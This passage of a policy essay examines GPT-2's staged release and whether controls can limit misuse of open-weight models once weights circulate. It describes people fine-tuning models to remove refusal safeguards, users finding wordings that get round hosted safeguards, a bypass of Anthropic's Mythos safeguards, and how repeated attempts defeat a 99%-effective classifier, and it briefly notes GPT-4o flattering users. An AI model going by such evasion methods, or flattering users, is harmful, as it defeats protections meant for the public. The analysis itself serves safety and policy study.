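Clark suspected that withholding the model had backfired by breaking with the field's habit of openness and provoking others into building their own versions. He named OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce. OpenGPT-2 fits this account well, since its creators argued openly against OpenAI's policy, but Grover fits less well because its developers also held back their larger models at first. Even if a full release in February would have led to fewer replications, it would also have given everyone the original, so the number of copies matters less for safety than how long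 the public had to wait for one.

Clark's last objection was about cost. He took a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019, doubled it to be conservative, and compared it with roughly $500 in 2024. "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years, he wrote. The hundredfold drop came slightly later than he claimed. Karpathy's full-size run, a month after Clark wrote, was about 64 times cheaper than the original, and by October 2025 his runs to match GPT-2's test score were more than a hundred times cheaper.

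Clark had become wary of policies based on confident forecasts, including licences for AI developers, because governments rarely give up powers. He still firmly supported only one recommendation from the 2019 post, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

### Why did so little misuse come to light?

In 2024 OpenAI said it had released the full GPT-2 because it "did not observe significant misuse effects". There are three possible reasons it observed so little, and they lead to different expectations about what should have happened next.

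| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The delay worked | Misuse rises once anyone can download the 1.5B model, unless defences have improved by then |
| GPT-2 was too weak to be useful | Misuse stays low after the release and rises with better models |
| Monitoring missed the misuse | Leaks, court cases or old posts later reveal campaigns that used GPT-2 |

The delay is the least convincing explanation for the lack of observed misuse. People could download and retrain the 124M and 355M models for months, so the delay could not have prevented their misuse, yet OpenAI found no strong evidence that they were misused. OpenGPT-2 gave the public a full-size model in August, with no visible effect on misuse by November, though fewer people had heard of it. Reported misuse did not rise after OpenAI's final release either. The delay might still have worked by giving websites time to prepare.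 If so, they should have records of GPT-2 campaigns that they recognised and blocked, and publishing those records would be the best evidence that the delay helped.

The second explanation agrees with Clark's account, in which the abuse came later and with better models. It needs refining, because Weiss showed that even the smallest GPT-2 could write usable short comments after a few hours of sorting. The model was good enough for this purpose, but a spammer may have gained little from it, since simple templates already produced comments by the million and hired writers needed less supervision. Someone could test this by asking former spammers and paid trolls whether they tried GPT-2 and why they gave it up, or by measuring how much time it would have saved them.

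Undetected misuse is the hardest possibility to rule out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists loss of visibility among the risks of releasing weights, because developers can no longer trace what people do with a model. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI caught state-backed hackers using its hosted models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out in its 2024 comments that the same groups could have run published weights on their own machines without contacting OpenAI. This doesn't mean that such groups used GPT-2, a much weaker model, but if they had, OpenAI would have had no similar way of finding out.

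Old posts could still provide some evidence. Researchers could run a GPT-2 detector on posts from before February 2019, when the public had no access to the model, and on posts from 2020. Let f be the share it flags in the older posts, all of them false alarms, and r the share it flags in the newer ones. If the detector catches a share a of GPT-2's text, the share s of newer posts that GPT-2 wrote is:

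s = (r − f) / (a − f)

Suppose the detector catches 95% of GPT-2's text and flags 5% of the older posts and 5.9% of the newer ones. Then s = 0.9 / 90, or 1%. Most individual flags would be wrong, but the false alarms largely cancel out in the comparison. The method would count harmless bots along with malicious ones, and a change in how people write could distort the estimate. It also works badly on short text or text from fine-tuned models. It could detect a flood of the kind Zelikman feared but would probably miss a small, careful operation.

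Amateurs, whose forums OpenAI was watching, most likely found that GPT-2 wasn't useful enough to justify the effort of misusing it. State-backed groups may have found it useless or used it without being noticed, and nobody outside those groups can yet say which.

### Staged release in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on open-weight models still recommends releasing them in steps, but changes what happens at each step. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of AI video generators and the sexual images people make with them, recommends that companies with enough resources widen access to a model gradually before publishing its weights. They can start with a beta test, or let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own servers. The company can then see what people try to do with the model and correct it before anyone else has a copy.

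OpenAI's staged release in 2019 could not provide this information, because each stage put a complete set of weights on other people's computers. OpenAI also had to guess how people would use the 1.5B model from what it could learn about a smaller one. A trial on its own servers would have let it observe how people used the 1.5B model directly.

Developers now also do more of the work before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that these early steps matter so much because nobody can undo a release. It describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before publishing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological work, which could help someone make a weapon. Other companies' open models did about as well.

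That last comparison matters because it addresses marginal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), broad agreement had emerged that open models should be judged this way. OpenAI reasoned similarly in November 2019, but it compared the credibility of the 1.5B model only with that of its own previous release, the 774M model. A fuller test would have included OpenGPT-2 and the cost of hiring a person to write the same text.

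## Can access controls prevent misuse once weights circulate?

Since November 2019, anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could download all four sizes. OpenAI had nothing left to withhold, and it couldn't recall the copies on other people's computers. Developers of later open-weight models, many of them far more capable, are in the same position. Developers, hosting sites and others have tried to control such models at five points:

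| Where the control acts | Example | Does it bind someone who already has a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | OpenAI delays the 1.5B model | No |
| On the site that hosts the file | Hugging Face blocks downloads | No |
| In the licence | Terms that forbid harmful uses | In law, but someone has to notice and enforce them |
| Inside the model | A developer removes dangerous material from the training data | Partly, because the user can retrain the model |
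| Where the output appears | Reddit bans a bot and its owner | Yes, on that site |

Licences mostly restrain people who have something to lose. A company with customers and assets will usually respect one, but a spammer has little reason to. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes such restrictions as hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Limiting who may have the weights is no more effective if one recipient passes them on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon spread over a peer-to-peer network, as those of AI Dungeon 2 had. 4chan users turned LLaMA into an antisemitic chatbot the same year.

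Controls on publishing and delivering content work whichever model produced it. Someone with a private copy of GPT-2 still needs Amazon to publish a fake review, or an email provider to deliver a phishing message. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Stop NCII, a non-profit that coordinates the removal of non-consensual sexual images across several websites at once. These controls fail where nobody moderates, such as in encrypted chats. They also depend on recognising abuse, and detectors still miss some machine-written text.

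### How Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Hugging Face had to deal with a model that was already public. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from 4chan's politics board. He called the result GPT-4chan, let it post on 4chan, and put the weights on Hugging Face. According to The Gradient, he released a video about it on 3 June.

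At first Hugging Face only disabled the widget that let visitors try the model on its web page. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted "not to make it easier to use the model", according to remarks reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He left the file up because Kilcher had clearly warned people about it and because he thought researchers could learn from testing it. Kilcher had reported that the model did better than similar ones on tests of "truthfulness".

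One critic suggested a procedure from medical research, in which applicants fill in a form, describe their study and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. A researcher at the AI company Cohere argued that Hugging Face should remove the weights to prevent further harm, since people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Hugging Face then blocked all downloads indefinitely and tried to find a way to give only researchers access.

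The block couldn't affect copies people had already downloaded, and The Next Web also puts the number of downloads at more than 1,000. It did stop casual visitors from downloading more. But GPT-J and 4chan's posts were still public, so a determined person could have repeated the fine-tuning.

In the discussion on GPT-4chan's Hugging Face page (*ykilcher/gpt-4chan*), one participant challenged critics to name a concrete harm that the model made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. One possible answer is that GPT-4chan saved people the trouble of fine-tuning a model themselves. That difference is real, but much smaller than the difference between having a language model and having none.

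Much of the anger was about the posts. Delangue called that part of the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the model's deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Liang later co-wrote Kapoor's paper, which argues that open weights have significant benefits. A person can support publishing models and still object to how someone uses one. Hugging Face had no power over the posts, which only 4chan could have removed.

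### The case for hosted access

If nobody can control copies of a model's weights, a developer can choose not to release them. Shevlane (2022) argues for this approach in *Structured Access*. Publishing the weights lets people copy the model as well as use it. A developer who keeps them on a server can give people limited use of the model without giving them a copy.

Shevlane thinks that publishing only some of the information is a poor compromise, because no amount of it allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Anyone who found substitute code online could use the full model, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. Shevlane considers OpenAI's release of smaller GPT-2 models similarly imprecise,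 because they were worse at writing in general, not just at writing fake news.

Hosted access needs rules on who may use the model and for what, and protection against users who modify or copy the model to escape those rules. A company can log requests, close accounts and change the rules when it learns of a new abuse. It can also limit how much text each customer generates, which makes it harder to train an imitation. When the model runs on a user's own computer, the user can alter the software that enforces any such protection, and Shevlane calls keeping the protection in place there "an uphill struggle".

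In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a hosted service instead of publishing its weights. Its reasons included income, the ability to respond to misuse, and the fact that few organisations could have run such a large model (OpenAI, 2020). At 2 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, compared with 3.1 GB for the largest GPT-2. Publishing GPT-3 would therefore have helped large companies much more than hobbyists, at least at first.

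OpenAI reviewed customers' GPT-3 products before launch, assessing how risky and open-ended they were and who would use them. It promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. It considered narrow products safer, and would probably have accepted Shevlane's example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. But AI Dungeon, where players could type anything, began using GPT-3 that same summer, and a year later OpenAI was demanding filters.

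OpenAI also learned from watching its customers, and reported two years after the launch that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

Hosted access has weaknesses too. Britain's NCSC has reported that criminals resell access to hosted models. Users also find wordings that get around the safeguards. Running a service costs more than uploading a file, so Shevlane suggested a shared hosting organisation for universities and small laboratories, with its own experts to decide who could use what.

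### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues accept that release is irreversible but object to treating this as proof of danger, since people could already do many of the things critics fear. They ask how much risk a release adds compared with existing tools or a hosted version of the same model, and propose six steps for finding out. The table applies these steps to Max Weiss's experiment, in which the smallest GPT-2 wrote more than half of the comments in a public consultation.

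| Step | Fake comments to a government agency |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | One person with modest skills swamps a consultation |
| Existing risk | Simple templates had already produced more than 21 million comments in 2017 |
| Existing defences | Researchers can spot comments that share a template |
| Evidence of added risk | Weiss's comments had no common template, and readers couldn't tell them from real ones |
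| Ease of new defences | An agency could verify identities, but commenters would lose their anonymity |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows whether anyone else has done this without owning up |

On this analysis, GPT-2 mainly weakened a defence that relied on comments being repetitive. A better detector wouldn't necessarily restore that defence, but checking who sent the comments might.

Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also assessed two risks themselves, and judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and the images had already harmed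 people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

The judgement on hacking dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. At that time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case where attackers had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attackers were using either open models or illegally resold hosted ones to run break-ins. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and wanted the assessment repeated as models and defences improved.

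A deeper difficulty is that the baseline moves. Suppose every new open model is only 3% more capable than the best one already available. No single release adds much, but after 24 of them the capability has doubled:

1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), warns that a developer who looks only at marginal risk could approve every step, and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

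### Defenders and the concentration of power

Open weights can also help people who defend against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a tool that looks for bugs by feeding programs unusual input. Defenders usually have better access than attackers to the systems they protect, so they can run such searches more thoroughly. A hospital or bank can analyse confidential records on its own machines without sending them to an AI company. Outside researchers can test a published model in ways its developer never planned, as the work on GPT-2's memorised text showed.

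This benefit depends on defenders acting on what they find. A software company can search its own code and release a fix, but its customers still have to install it. With fake reviews or propaganda, the defender is often a website that needs a good detector more than another text generator.

Another objection to hosted access is that it lets a few companies decide what everyone may do with a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model sets the limits alone, while people can adapt an open one to their own standards. In AI Dungeon, for example, Latitude's filter blocked innocent stories, and the company's staff read private ones.

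Shevlane replies that someone with a copy of a model is free to use it as they like but has no power over how others use it. For example, AI Dungeon players who moved to local copies could write what they wanted, but they gained no say in Latitude's rules. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies regulate access, as governments do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children.

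He also doubts that spreading a technology spreads power evenly. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones allowed to make arrests. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor staff, but an employee can't install the same system to monitor the boss.

The case for access controls is stronger for surveillance than for writing. GPT-2 let Gwern and disumbrationist do things that would otherwise have required OpenAI's permission, without harming anyone else. Outside regulation would also have to be fairly good to improve on company control. If the regulator shares the company's priorities or makes decisions in secret, users gain little from a second authority.

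### Skill, hardware and convenience

A control can be useful without stopping everyone. Kapoor and colleagues note that even when weights are public, people may lack the expertise or computing power to use them. Delangue's first step, disabling the widget, followed the same reasoning. It prevents misuse by people unwilling to install a model themselves, and they probably outnumber determined attackers.

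GPT-2's history supports this, but only for a while. Every user faces the difficulty of getting a model running, but one programmer can remove it for all of them. If setup takes 20 hours, only people who expect the model to be worth that much time will bother. If someone spends 100 hours writing an installer that takes half an hour to use, almost anyone curious can try the model. Familiarcycle's installer for AI Dungeon 2 did roughly this six weeks after the publication of a guide with eight awkward steps, and Woolf's notebook did the same for fine-tuning.

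Wrappers also weaken the safeguards that developers train into a model, such as refusing dangerous requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable such safeguards. A user who wants such a model no longer needs to know how to fine-tune. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove models that break their rules, but have trouble finding them among so many uploads.

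Hardware has remained a more effective barrier because models have grown. By the formula used for GPT-2, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 4 bits each, too much for nearly all home graphics cards. But a person with a credit card and an account with a cloud company can rent a single H100 chip, which has 80 GB, for about $3 an hour, based on the price Willison gave for a machine with eight.

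Companies that rent out computing power could also apply controls. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish general cloud services from companies that specialise in running open models for customers. The specialised companies know which models they are running and could work with the developers to watch for abuse. This wouldn't help with GPT-2, which runs on a cheap laptop, and it will help less with any model as home computers improve.

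Inconvenience also deters honest users. A teacher or poet may give up at the same step as a would-be spammer, and the spammer may have more to gain by continuing. Relying on obstacles to gain time, as OpenAI did in 2019, therefore makes sense only if somebody uses that time to prepare. The tools that ended the delay for GPT-2 took a few weeks to several months to write, and AI systems that write code can presumably produce similar tools much faster.

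### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers have looked for safeguards that would still work after others copied the weights. They can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can leave it off. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from any model, so the realistic aim is to make removal harder.

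A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. They then compared the models' knowledge using multiple-choice questions on harmless but related biology.

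The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list and passed those containing fewer than two of them, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or discard. The second stage matters because word lists are crude. Gwern, for example, found that one such list removed lines of poetry containing "Pakistan". The procedure took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total.

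The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the targeted biology, and O'Brien and colleagues measured no loss of general ability. The models also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models protected by the best earlier methods. The researchers don't regard this as a permanent barrier. They think someone able to retrain a model a little can usually retrain it more, though good training material may be hard to get.

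Another limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a document, which the model can still use. None of the defences in the study withstood every attack, and the experiment used fairly small models that hadn't been trained to hold a conversation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release advanced models, describes safeguards like these as "early-stage and technically demanding".

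Filtering training data would probably have done little against the misuse OpenAI feared in 2019. O'Brien and colleagues found that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but apparently not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. A fake review requires no secret knowledge and uses the same English as a real one, and a model trained without reviews, news stories or angry comments wouldn't have been very useful. Casper and colleagues see a similar difficulty with hacking, because the skills for attacking a computer system overlap with those for protecting it.

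A developer can keep control of a model by withholding something needed to run it, either by publishing only part of the model and running the rest on a server, or by encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as steps before a full release, since the user can't run the model alone. The most secure form of encryption is very slow, and current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has.

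Developers can also put a hidden mark in the weights to help them recognise a copy later. The mark doesn't prevent misuse, but it could help trace which model a criminal used or prove that a company broke a licence.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Since users can change a published model, testing it as released isn't enough. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, removing their refusals and then trying to improve them at biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

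The biology version beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally slightly better than other open models. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, on average the biology version matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model.

The extra training barely improved the altered model's hacking. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the exercises that required breaking into a simulated network. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model didn't reach that level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

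These tests were much more demanding than those for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI's partners at Middlebury had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, but nobody had published an attempt to find out how much harm an expert could do with it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model whose developer has reported such tests before release.

The researchers acknowledge that they compared gpt-oss with other open models that hadn't been given the same hostile training, so gpt-oss may have added even less to the existing risk than the scores indicate. But OpenAI may have missed ways of making its own model more dangerous. The data was limited, and an attacker could have used more elaborate software around the model.

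OpenAI had also tried mild data filtering. It roughly halved the text from several biology collections, but this had no clear effect on the model's scores. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly, which may explain their better result.

Developers also learn little from a pre-release test about what attackers will be able to do later. Software for the 2019 copies of GPT-2 improved year after year, and software for copies of gpt-oss will too. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face a month. OpenAI can't return those copies to an earlier version, as it did with its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025 after finding that an update flattered users excessively.

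### American and European policy

Governments have so far imposed few special restrictions on open weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the US government access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed AI companies how the reviews would work. Developers would submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing, while American open-weight models were exempt. The scheme is voluntary, and the White House does not plan to publish it, as Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

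The government therefore tests models that developers could still withdraw, but not open models, which can't be recalled. A possible justification is that the most capable models are closed, so testing them first covers the greatest dangers. According to Xinhua, people familiar with the plan told US media that open models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough in capability. By then, people would already have copies of any dangerous open model released earlier without review.

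Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* that companies including those three published an open letter in July opposing such restrictions. They argued that the rules would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems. The second point is a marginal-risk argument applied to countries. If a similar model is available from China, stopping an American company from publishing one does little to keep criminals from getting it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

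The government could try to use export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at certain chokepoints. Requiring licences to publish weights might also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends designing a licensing system as if the protection applied.

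The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. Under Article 53, developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide some of the documentation required of others, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls "systemic risk". Even then, the duties fall on the developer. They can affect whether a company publishes a model and how it tests the model first, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

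### Anthropic's Mythos models

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a hosted model in ways that would be impossible for a model whose weights had been published. Its Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which can help people repair systems or break into them. In April the company gave a preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In early June it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards, but continued to limit access to Mythos.

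Someone then found a way around the safeguards. The US government responded with an export-control order, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, could still use the preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have access.

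By late June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected organisations. Both models returned on 1 July, about three weeks after Fable 5's public launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 had a new classifier to screen for misuse, which blocked the technique behind the order in "over 99% of cases".

A 99% success rate isn't enough if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

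1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic can see repeated attempts on its own servers and close the account long before the hundredth attempt. An attacker with a local copy could switch the classifier off.

The same episode supports the objections to hosted access. Security specialists called for an end to the export controls because the controls put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. ENISA had not misused anything, but it lost access because of a foreign government's decision. An agency with the weights on its own computers could have continued its work.

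Anthropic's control over these abilities will also last only until someone publishes a comparable model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as the April preview of Mythos should appear between October 2026 and April 2027.
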